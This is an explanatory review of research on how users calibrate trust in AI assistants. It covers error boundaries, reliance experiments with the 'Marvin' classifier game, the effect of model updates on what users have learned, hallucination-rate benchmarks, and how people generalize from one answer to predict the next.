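# How users learn where an AI assistant is reliable, and how its description as a specialist, collaborator or oracle affects that learning

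## What a user has to learn about an AI assistant

People use a single AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for many tasks, including drafting letters, reading contracts, finding bugs and looking up drug doses. It does some of these much better than others. The user has to decide whether to accept, check or ignore each answer, usually without knowing whether it is right. Researchers have studied this kind of decision since the 1980s, at first with decision aids and control-room equipment and more recently with language models, the systems behind today's assistants. Most of their experiments measure how much people trust a system, while fewer measure whether people learn where it fails.

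### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the later work builds on Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, which with an assistant means accepting its output or acting on it.

People's trust in a machine often doesn't match their use of it. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects whether they use it. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an advice-giving program improved people's sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering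 Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) includes this result in its account of the field's early history. The result is a good reason not to treat answers to a trust questionnaire as a record of what people do.

Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Lee and See describe a case of each from before language models. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

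Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that lower trust would reduce useful reliance as well as overreliance. Users instead need a way to hold back when, and only when, the system is wrong.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They add two further properties, resolution and specificity, which matter more for a general assistant. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a system ranges from excellent to useless but the user's trust only moves from "fairly good" to "fairly poor", resolution is low. Functional specificity is high when trust reflects the capability of each separate function rather than of the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. A person's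 trust can therefore match a system's average reliability exactly and still not help them judge whether it is reliable in a particular case.

Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. Even the early papers defined calibration differently. Bauhs and Cooke tied it to what users did, while Lee and Moray, writing in the same year, tied it to what users felt. Here, calibrated trust means trust that matches the assistant's reliability on each task as well as on average.

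### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time on task A and 30% of the time on task B, while the user, working alone, is right 60% of the time on both. If the work is half A and half B, the assistant also averages 60%.

| What the user does | Right on A | Right on B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone throughout | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accepts every answer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
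| Accepts half the answers, at random | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Accepts on A, works alone on B | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Works alone on A, accepts on B | 60% | 30% | 45% |

A user who knows only the 60% average has no reason to treat A and B differently, so they gain nothing from the assistant, however much they rely on it. A user who knows both figures reaches 75%, while one who mixes up the two figures does worse than someone with no assistant.

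In the table, overall accuracy is 0.60 + 0.15 × (*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of the assistant's answers that the user accepts on A and B. Accepting an answer on A in place of one's own adds 30 points to the chance of being right, accepting one on B takes away 30, and each task is half the work. Accuracy therefore depends on the difference between the two shares, not on the total amount of reliance. A change that made users accept 20 points more on both tasks would produce a large rise in reliance, and probably in trust, without changing their accuracy. Low resolution limits accuracy for the same reason. A user who accepts 65% of the answers on A and 55% on B is right to rely on the assistant more for A, but still gets only 61.5% of the work right.

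This example uses numbers that show the advantage of knowing the assistant's accuracy on each task clearly, and other mixes of tasks make that advantage smaller. If three quarters of the work is task A, the assistant's average accuracy rises to 75%, and a user who knows only that average can do well by accepting everything. A user who knows the accuracy on each task gets 82.5% right, so the advantage shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5. The average also goes out of date whenever the mix of work changes.

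A user who knows both figures, and so is right 75% of the time, still accepts the one answer in ten on A that is wrong and rejects the three in ten on B that are right. A user who could recognise each wrong answer, and fell back on their own work only then, would be right 96% of the time on A and 72% on B, or 84% overall (assuming that the user's own mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's). That user would need to know the error boundary, the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

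### Why a general assistant is harder to learn than a single-purpose tool

Unlike a single-purpose tool, a general assistant has no short list of functions for the user to learn about. The user decides what counts as "the same task", and may separate tasks in ways unrelated to where the assistant's performance changes.

Those changes can be sharp. A system has jagged capability when it fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users getting a clear, correct answer to one prompt and a plausible, wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Small changes in wording, length or formatting can change which one the user gets. The paper's model includes performance that varies across tasks and users who can't at first see where it is good or bad. Either problem would be manageable alone, because users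 would need to know only the average if performance were even, and could avoid the weak spots if they could see them.

Researchers only partly understand why AI assistants have the weak spots they do. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied neural networks trained on an artificial task whose intermediate quantities were known exactly. The networks learned those quantities unevenly, which partly explained their failures on the final task. If something similar holds for large models, which the experiment doesn't establish, a failure may come from a step that the user never sees.

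Even as models have improved, their abilities have still been described as uneven. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, suggested the phrase "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for the leading models of the time. He put them above human level in some areas but thought human expertise was often needed to work out where they could be relied on (reproduced in Willison, 2025). By November 2026 the models were far stronger, and Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick had used the same phrase for Anthropic's newest model.

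Wrong answers also tend to look like right ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, includes a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. The paper's example of an incorrect answer is 28.0, given with its units and to one decimal place, and a user who didn't already know the value couldn't tell from the answer that it was wrong. In another example, which counts as no answer, the model admits that it isn't certain of the exact value. That response would have been far more useful to the user.

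New versions can also undo what a user has learned. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The firm's tests of two Google versions were even closer together, with *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) appearing on September 30 and the tests of Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, though Google at first gave both models only to selected users. A new version is usually better on average, but not at every task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the firm's general index but 14 points lower on one question-answering test, because it left out key facts more often. Someone who had learned to expect complete answers from the old version would be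 wrong about the new one, and the higher overall score would not reveal the change.

### How often current models guess

If assistants reliably admitted when they didn't know something, users would have much less to learn. Current models differ enormously in this. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, which Jackson and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis, tests models on short factual questions without web search or other tools. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software, and only an expert would know the answers. The model is told to answer only when confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). It leaves out earlier questions that had become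 too easy for the leading models, so older scores aren't comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. The formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get fully right, not among all its answers. A model that got 90 questions out of 100 right and guessed wrongly on the other ten would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

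Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November the firm measured 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's models ran at their high reasoning setting and the others at their maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on these questions despite its high rate, so answering many questions correctly and declining to answer the others are evidently separate abilities.

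A user would probably rather know how often the assistant is wrong when it does give an answer. The published figures allow a rough estimate for some of the models. Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and 11% of the remaining 42% is a little under 5%, so about one in 14 of its answers was wrong, leaving partially correct ones aside. Claude Opus 5.5's hallucination rate and its net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, so roughly one in five of its answers was wrong. This gap is much smaller than the one between the two hallucination rates, 11% and 50%, but users still need different habits with each model. The fact that the assistant answered at all is fairly good evidence that the answer is right with Carbon, but weaker evidence with Opus 5.5, so a user who switched from Carbon to Opus 5.5 and trusted its answers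 as much as before would overrely on them.

These questions are hard, and many assistants can search the web in ordinary use, so the absolute figures probably don't apply to everyday work. The differences between models seem more informative. A single figure also doesn't cover all subjects. In the original 2025 tests, models from three different companies led across the six subject areas. The benchmark has no human participants, so it shows how much users have to learn about the assistants, but not whether they learn it.

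### What a framing could change

Before a user starts working with an AI assistant, a company, an employer or the assistant's own opening message describes it. This description is the assistant's framing, which is separate from how well it performs. A specialist framing presents the assistant as a tool for one field, with limits outside it. A collaborator framing presents it as a partner whose work the user shares and checks. An oracle framing presents or treats it as an authority whose answer settles the question.

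Lee and See write that people judge a machine partly by its purpose, which is a reason to expect such descriptions to matter. People who know what a machine's designers meant it to do tend to trust it to do that. They also infer from its purpose how it works and how well it will perform. Lee and See add that context affects both people's initial trust and how they interpret what they see afterwards, although in 2004 they found very little research that tested this for automation.

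A framing could therefore change a user's starting belief about the assistant, the weight the user gives to each new piece of evidence, or how much the user checks, and so how much evidence the user gets. A calculation for task B, where the assistant is right 30% of the time, shows why these effects should be kept separate. A user begins by expecting 60%, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers. The assistant then gives 20 answers, of which six are right. A user who checks all 20 and counts them fully will now expect (6 + 6) ÷ (10 + 20), or 40%.

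Now let a framing interfere:

- It raises the starting belief to 75%. The user ends at (7.5 + 6) ÷ 30, which is 45%.
- It leads the user to give each new answer only half weight. The user ends at (6 + 3) ÷ 20, which is 45%.
- It leads the user to check only ten of the answers, three of them right. The user ends at (6 + 3) ÷ 20, which is 45% again.

An experiment that asked people about their trust only at the end could not tell these apart, and they have different consequences. A high starting belief wears off as evidence comes in. Something similar seems to happen between people, where Lee and See report that a general disposition to trust matters most early in a relationship. A user who gives the evidence half weight also comes down to 30%, but more slowly, provided they discount right and wrong answers alike. If they excuse only the failures, perhaps by blaming an unclear question, and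 so give wrong answers half weight and right ones full weight, their belief settles near 46%, however many answers they see. A user who stops checking altogether stays at 60%.

A framing can also affect a user's belief about one task and not another. An accurate specialist framing would raise the starting belief for task A and lower it for task B, and that difference is what the user in the two-task example needs to know. An inaccurate one would push users towards the bottom row of the table. General praise for the assistant doesn't distinguish between tasks, and a user who hasn't tried task B may judge the assistant on it by what they saw on task A, which is called belief carryover.

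## Experiments on learning when a classifier errs

The boundary between an AI system's right and wrong answers, called its error boundary, can be easy or hard to learn regardless of how many errors the system makes. This idea comes from two studies published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They used classifiers, which are AI systems that sort inputs into a few fixed categories. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats the error boundary as a function that takes an input and the system's answer and returns "right" or "wrong". The user's mental model is a second function, which takes only the features the user can see and returns "trust" or "don't trust". Users overrely when they trust a wrong answer and underrely when they don't trust a right one.

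### A game with a fallible helper

Participants worked on a simulated assembly line, labeling each passing object as defective or not. An AI system named Marvin suggested a label. Participants could press Accept, which made Marvin's label final, or Compute, which always produced the right label but earned nothing.

| | Marvin right | Marvin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

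After every choice, participants saw what they had earned. They could see features such as an object's shape, colour and size, but not its contents, while Marvin had access to everything. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so participants couldn't get better at spotting defects. They could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, so their scores measure that learning directly, unlike a trust questionnaire. Accepting Marvin's answer has a positive expected payoff only when its chance of error is below 20%.

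People learned as the rounds went on, and the gap between their earnings and the maximum possible shrank. Bansal and colleagues trace one participant whose Marvin always failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, this person began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones, and lost money on those too. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45, and the participant eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. This person took dozens of rounds to learn a rule with two features, with payment after each round.

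The researchers hired 25 people per condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove those who weren't trying. But the score was also the outcome being measured, so this step would have removed people who tried but never found the rule. The study therefore probably overstates how well people learn. Comparisons between conditions are less affected, though a hard condition presumably had more of these people.

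### Parsimony, dimensionality and stochasticity

Parsimony is how simple the rule describing the errors is. "Marvin fails on red squares" is more parsimonious than "Marvin fails on red squares and on small circles". Participants earned more with the simpler rule. Bansal and colleagues show the difference in a chart of total scores but don't state its size in the text.

The evidence on the length of a single rule is less consistent. With the number of visible features held constant, scores rose as the rule gained conditions (from "small" to "small circles", say), which the researchers attributed to the errors becoming more specific. Yet Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) report in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that people form a mental model more easily when the rule has fewer conditions. Both could be true, since a narrow rule may be harder to find but still reduce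 scores less if few objects fall under it.

Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each object. In a chart, scores generally fell as this number rose, which is unsurprising because more features allow more possible rules. If every feature has two possible values, the number of rules that combine two features, such as "small circles", is 12 with three features, 40 with five and 180 with ten. Hiding features would leave participants fewer rules to consider, but it could also hide the cause of the errors. If Marvin failed only on small circles with metal inside, a participant who couldn't see the contents would find that it failed on some small circles and not others, for no visible reason.

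This inconsistency is called stochasticity. For example, an error boundary is non-stochastic if Marvin fails on every small circle and on nothing else. The study compared four levels of stochasticity, and the payoffs give the value of accepting Marvin's recommendation at each level.

| Chance of error under the rule | Chance of error elsewhere | Average pay for accepting under the rule | Average pay for accepting elsewhere |
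|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

When Marvin made errors only under the rule, the share of participants who chose the best action rose over time and reached 100%. When it also made errors elsewhere, the share stayed close to 50% and hardly improved. This is the largest effect for which the text of *Beyond Accuracy* gives figures, but learning may not fully explain it. An error rate of 15% is just under the 20% at which accepting stops paying, and a person would need to see about 200 objects to tell the two rates apart with any confidence. Even someone who could tell them apart would gain only a cent per object. Participants may have failed to find the rule, or found it and seen little reason to accept Marvin's answers anywhere.

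### Why a less accurate system can earn more

Suppose one system is right on 80 objects out of 100 and fails only on small circles, while another is right on 90 and its ten errors follow no visible pattern. Users earn 4 cents for each right answer they accept, lose 16 cents for each wrong one, and earn nothing for objects they compute themselves. A user who knows that the first system fails on small circles accepts the other 80 answers, computes the remaining 20 and earns 320 cents. A user of the second system can do no better than accept everything, which earns 360 cents and loses 160, leaving 200. The second system would have to be right 96% of the time to earn its user 320 cents. However, the first system's user has to discover the rule, and the 120-cent advantage covers at most seven wrong answers accepted along the way.

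The advantage depends on errors being expensive. If a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16, both systems would earn 320 cents, and if it cost less than 4, the more accurate one would earn more. The advantage also depends on the Compute button, which is never wrong, and few people have a fallback that reliable.

*Beyond Accuracy* recommends that developers weigh learnable errors against accuracy, but the study didn't have people use a pair of systems like these. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried to build classifiers along related lines. In their model a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *β*. Doing the task oneself costs an extra *λ* and gives the right answer with probability *a*. A rational user then accepts the system's answer when its stated confidence is at least

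*a* − *λ* ÷ (1 + *β*)

For a user who never makes mistakes, with *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the user does the work anyway, so extra accuracy there doesn't help the team. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to maximize the team's payoff instead of accuracy alone.

This worked on one artificial dataset, where a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% but the average payoff from the decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On the four real datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital), that payoff fell for both types of classifier tested, even though the payoff predicted from the classifiers' own confidence usually rose. No people took part in the experiments. As the arithmetic shows, a less accurate system can lead to better decisions, but this training method didn't produce such a system on real data.

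### What an update does to a user's knowledge

In an example from the group's work on updates, a doctor uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital, and learns over a year that it can be trusted on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor's mental model is now dangerous because it leads the doctor to trust the new system on those patients.

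Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible when it preserves what users have learned to rely on. The group's measure of this is a score:

compatibility = inputs that both versions get right ÷ inputs that the old version gets right

For example, an old version might be right on 80 of 100 inputs and a new one on 85. If the new version is still right on all of the original 80, compatibility is 1. If it is right on only 70 of them and on 15 others, compatibility is 0.875, and a user who had correctly learned to trust the old version on those 80 inputs now meets ten unexpected errors. The researchers also define compatibility for an individual user, which counts only the inputs on which that person trusted the system. New errors on elderly patients therefore don't lower compatibility for a user who never relied on the system for those patients.

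To measure how an update affects people, Bansal and colleagues ran the Marvin game for 150 rounds and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after round 75. One group got a compatible update, after which Marvin erred only on objects covered by the old error rule. For example, if it had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. People who got the compatible update earned more than people who got no update. People who got the incompatible update earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when it erred. Their performance dropped after the change and then settled.

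The payoffs made that loss very likely. Someone who knows the rule perfectly earns 4 cents for every object Marvin gets right, so five extra points of accuracy are worth 0.2 cents per object, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong answer out of habit costs 16 cents. Over a longer period, the update would make up for such losses, taking 80 objects per mistake, or fewer with a larger gain in accuracy. The experiment shows that a better system can leave its users worse off for a while, but how long depends on the stakes and the size of the improvement.

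Ordinary training doesn't preserve compatibility. The group trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every new version performed better, yet compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40, so the least compatible update got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility. This reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but more as compatibility got high.

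### Updates to language models

Language models lose correct answers between versions too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, which is one minus the compatibility score. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, both small models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose by 2.1 points, but the new version lost 29.3% of the old one's right answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lost only 2.6%. What a user had learned about which questions the old model got right would therefore be badly out of date for the academic test, though still accurate for the mathematics. Some of the 29.3% is probably luck, because the old version got only about four in ten of those questions right and must have guessed a fair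 number. The new version could miss a question that the old one had guessed correctly without any change in ability.

To account for chance variation in the answers, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave OpenAI's models each of 900 test items 50 times. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three of their tests, which covered knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the items in each test, the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were still inconsistent, so everyday requests may well be less affected.

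Whether a model update helps can depend on how the user words the task. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, agreement with human graders on one dataset fell from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions and rose from 39% to 45% under another.

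OpenAI and Google now release new versions weeks apart, so users may have little time to benefit from what they learn. Suppose someone asks an assistant ten questions of one kind each day and finds out whether two of the answers are correct. Collecting 45 checked answers, roughly what the participant with the small circles needed, takes more than three weeks. If a new version arrives after six weeks, the user has had less than three weeks to use what they learned. Most of it will still hold for the new version, since most items in Xu and Wu's tests didn't reliably change, but the user can't know which part to discard.

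Some evidence suggests that people notice a change of model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who had settled into stable ways of phrasing requests to GPT-3.5. When they moved to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a new user's. However, these people had chosen to switch, and someone whose assistant changes without notice has less reason to start exploring. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found that users who wrote negative reviews of a chatbot app often compared the new version with earlier ones. Changes in phrasing and complaints do not directly measure whether users found the new errors.

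### From the game to an open-ended assistant

The Marvin game made learning about as easy as it could be. Participants had only a few visible features to consider, and they could tell from the payment after each accepted answer whether it was right, which users of real assistants often don't find out. The task was also the same for every object, whereas users of an assistant have to guess from its answer to one question how well it will answer a quite different one. In one respect the game was harder than real use, because participants couldn't judge Marvin's labels for themselves. Someone reading an essay or running a piece of code can catch some errors without knowing where they tend to occur.

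An assistant's error boundary is also partly random. While choosing their tests, Xu and Wu put sample items to three OpenAI models ten times each. On widely used tests, at least one of the models was right on some attempts and wrong on others (a success rate between 10% and 90%) for between 7% and 27% of items. Even a user who took in every detail of such an item could not predict from it which attempts would fail. But the models were close to consistent on most items in those tests, so users can still learn a good deal about where the models err.

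The closest recent experiment with generative AI, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), measured reliance. The 577 participants, all US adults, saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

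Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. This was a weak response, because the tool's value to participants would have fallen from 45 cents to 25 if they had expected it to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than failures on complex ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

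The result is compatible with the 2019 findings because it concerns a different question. People can notice that a tool fails on simple diagrams about as easily as they can notice that it fails on complex ones, and the main comparison was of average bids, not of whether people bid less on the diagrams the tool tended to get wrong. Anthis and colleagues propose varying how noticeable the pattern is, for example by tying the errors to unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect errors that people can't make sense of to reduce reliance more than errors in surprising places.

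## Guessing from one answer how the assistant will do on another question

In the Marvin game, every object posed the same kind of task. But a person who has seen a general assistant explain a tax rule may next have to decide whether to trust it with a tenancy agreement. Nobody can test an assistant on everything, so users generalize from the few answers they have seen. Most experiments on this generalization measure people's beliefs about an AI system. Some also compare those beliefs with what the system can do, which shows whether people are learning where it fails.

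### Beliefs, choices and performance

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set this process out in symbols. Let *x* be a question and *f* a model, so that *f*(*x*) is the model's answer. The function *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A benchmark, or standard test, fixes the questions in advance and gives each one a weight *p*(*x*), with the weights adding up to 1. The model's score is then

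Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where Σ means adding up over all the questions. On a test of 100 equally weighted questions, every *p*(*x*) is 0.01 and the score is simply the share of correct answers.

The users of a general assistant choose the questions themselves. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), the share of users' questions to model *f* that are question *x*. (The bar means "given".) Performance in use becomes

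Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

The model now affects the score in two ways. A better model gives more correct answers, but it may also change what people ask.

What people ask a model depends on what they believe it can answer. The symbol *b*(*x*|*f*) stands for a user's belief, from 0 to 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. A cautious user might ask only questions for which this belief is above 0.9. Once the user has seen the model answer another question, *x*′, the belief becomes *b*(*x*|*x*′, *f*), which Vafa and colleagues call the human generalization function. If the user thinks *x*′ is unrelated to *x*, the belief stays the same.

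### How a better model can have a worse record

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do all arithmetic. Model 1 can do nothing else, while Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The question counts here are invented.

| Type of question | Number | Model 1 right | Model 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
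| Single-variable calculus | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Multivariable calculus | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All questions | 100 | 60 | 70 |

Model 2 gets everything right that Model 1 does, and ten more, so it scores higher on any fixed test. But suppose a user sees Model 1 fail at calculus and from then on asks it only the 60 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The same user sees Model 2 solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do the easier kind of calculus too, and asks it all 100 questions, of which it gets 70 right. The better model is then less accurate in use, at 70% compared with 100% for Model 1.

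Model 2 can score lower on performance in use and still leave the user better off. It gave ten more correct answers than Model 1, along with 30 wrong ones. If a correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts *c*, the user gets 60 from Model 1 and 70 − 30*c* from Model 2, so Model 2 is worse for the user only when *c* is above one third. The formula for performance in use counts only the questions that users chose to ask, so a model that people trusted with a single easy question would score 100% if it answered correctly.

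Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the worse one gets something right. The proof uses the most extreme case, in which people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right. How often reversals happen in practice depends on how people generalize.

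### What people infer from a single answer

The researchers surveyed people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles. The final dataset has 18,972 of these judgements.

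In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers didn't change people's beliefs about how the assistant would do on the other question. This is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is hardly evidence of ability at arithmetic. But it also means that a user who has tried an assistant on a few tasks still has only their starting beliefs about most others. After the pilot, the researchers picked pairs likely to change people's minds, so the full dataset overstates how often people generalize.

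The changes were partly predictable. After training on the survey, BERT, a small language model from 2018, could distinguish a pair that changed beliefs from one that didn't 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. BERT's predictions also suggest that mistakes have more influence than successes. On random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. A correct answer to a basic question about colours was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One respondent explained a rating by saying, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

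A smaller survey tested whether such guesses are accurate. It used only school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from language models. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. For language models, the link between respondents' confidence and actual performance was much less clear. Attitudes to AI can't explain this difference, because respondents didn't know which answers came from language models. However, the human answers came from just 15 people.

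In the main survey, some respondents saw a correct answer to a puzzle about football players swapping positions and became more confident that the model would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording. The researchers gave both puzzles to Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, which solved only the first. Researchers may make similar assumptions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns against assuming that a model that can define a concept such as metaphor will also be good at recognizing examples of it, as a person would be.

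### The 2024 ranking of larger and smaller models

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's beliefs would match the models' answers. On each question, a model scores *b* if it is right and *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, where *b* is the user's belief that it will be right and *α* sets how much mistakes matter. The researchers then rescale the total to between 0 and 1. A user with a given *α* should rely on the model only when *b* is at least *α* ÷ (1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* = 1 and 99% when *α* = 99.

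| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

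The differences at the 99% threshold are tiny, though. Almost all the weight there falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. On those questions, the estimated belief that the model would be right was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. Even this gap needn't mean that people generalized badly. GPT-4 was right more often, so people would more often have seen it give a correct answer first, and they could reasonably have expected more of it on other questions, including the ones it got wrong.

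The ranking also uses BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, not answers from people who had seen these eight models at work. The score averages over all the sampled pairs of questions instead of simulating which questions a user would choose to ask. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking gives little evidence of how current models would compare.

### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

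A person who fails at something easy will usually fail at harder things too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people expect the same of AI, and call this human projection.

Their theory starts from the idea that people explain performance by a single level of ability and by the difficulty of the task. On this view, failing an easy task is a worse sign than failing a hard one. If weak students fail an easy problem 20% of the time and strong students 2%, a weak student is ten times as likely to fail it. If the figures for a hard problem are 80% and 40%, a weak student is only twice as likely to fail. Success works the other way round, so success on a hard problem is the better sign. The theory adds that people misjudge what is hard for an AI:

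perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user knows exactly what is hard for the AI, and at 1 the user assumes that the same things are hard for the AI as for people.

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, and it failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard. The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and paid them for accuracy.

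On average, people put the assistant's chance of answering correctly at 80%, which is almost exactly right. But they guessed too high for the easiest problems, at around 90%, and too low for the hardest, at around 65%. The actual chance was about the same for both.

Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT when the questions got harder. However, the 10% of this group who thought most highly of other people's mathematical ability gave estimates very similar to those for ChatGPT. People may therefore have thought of ChatGPT much as they would a person who is good at mathematics.

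Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and then revised their estimate of its chances on another, which was always hard. Based on the study's regression results, a success on a very hard problem raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. The result for failures is better evidence for projection, although the effect is smaller. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that a hard success may have counted for more simply because it resembled the hard problem people had to predict. Similarity can't explain the result for failures, because the easy problems resembled that problem less and failures on them still had more effect.

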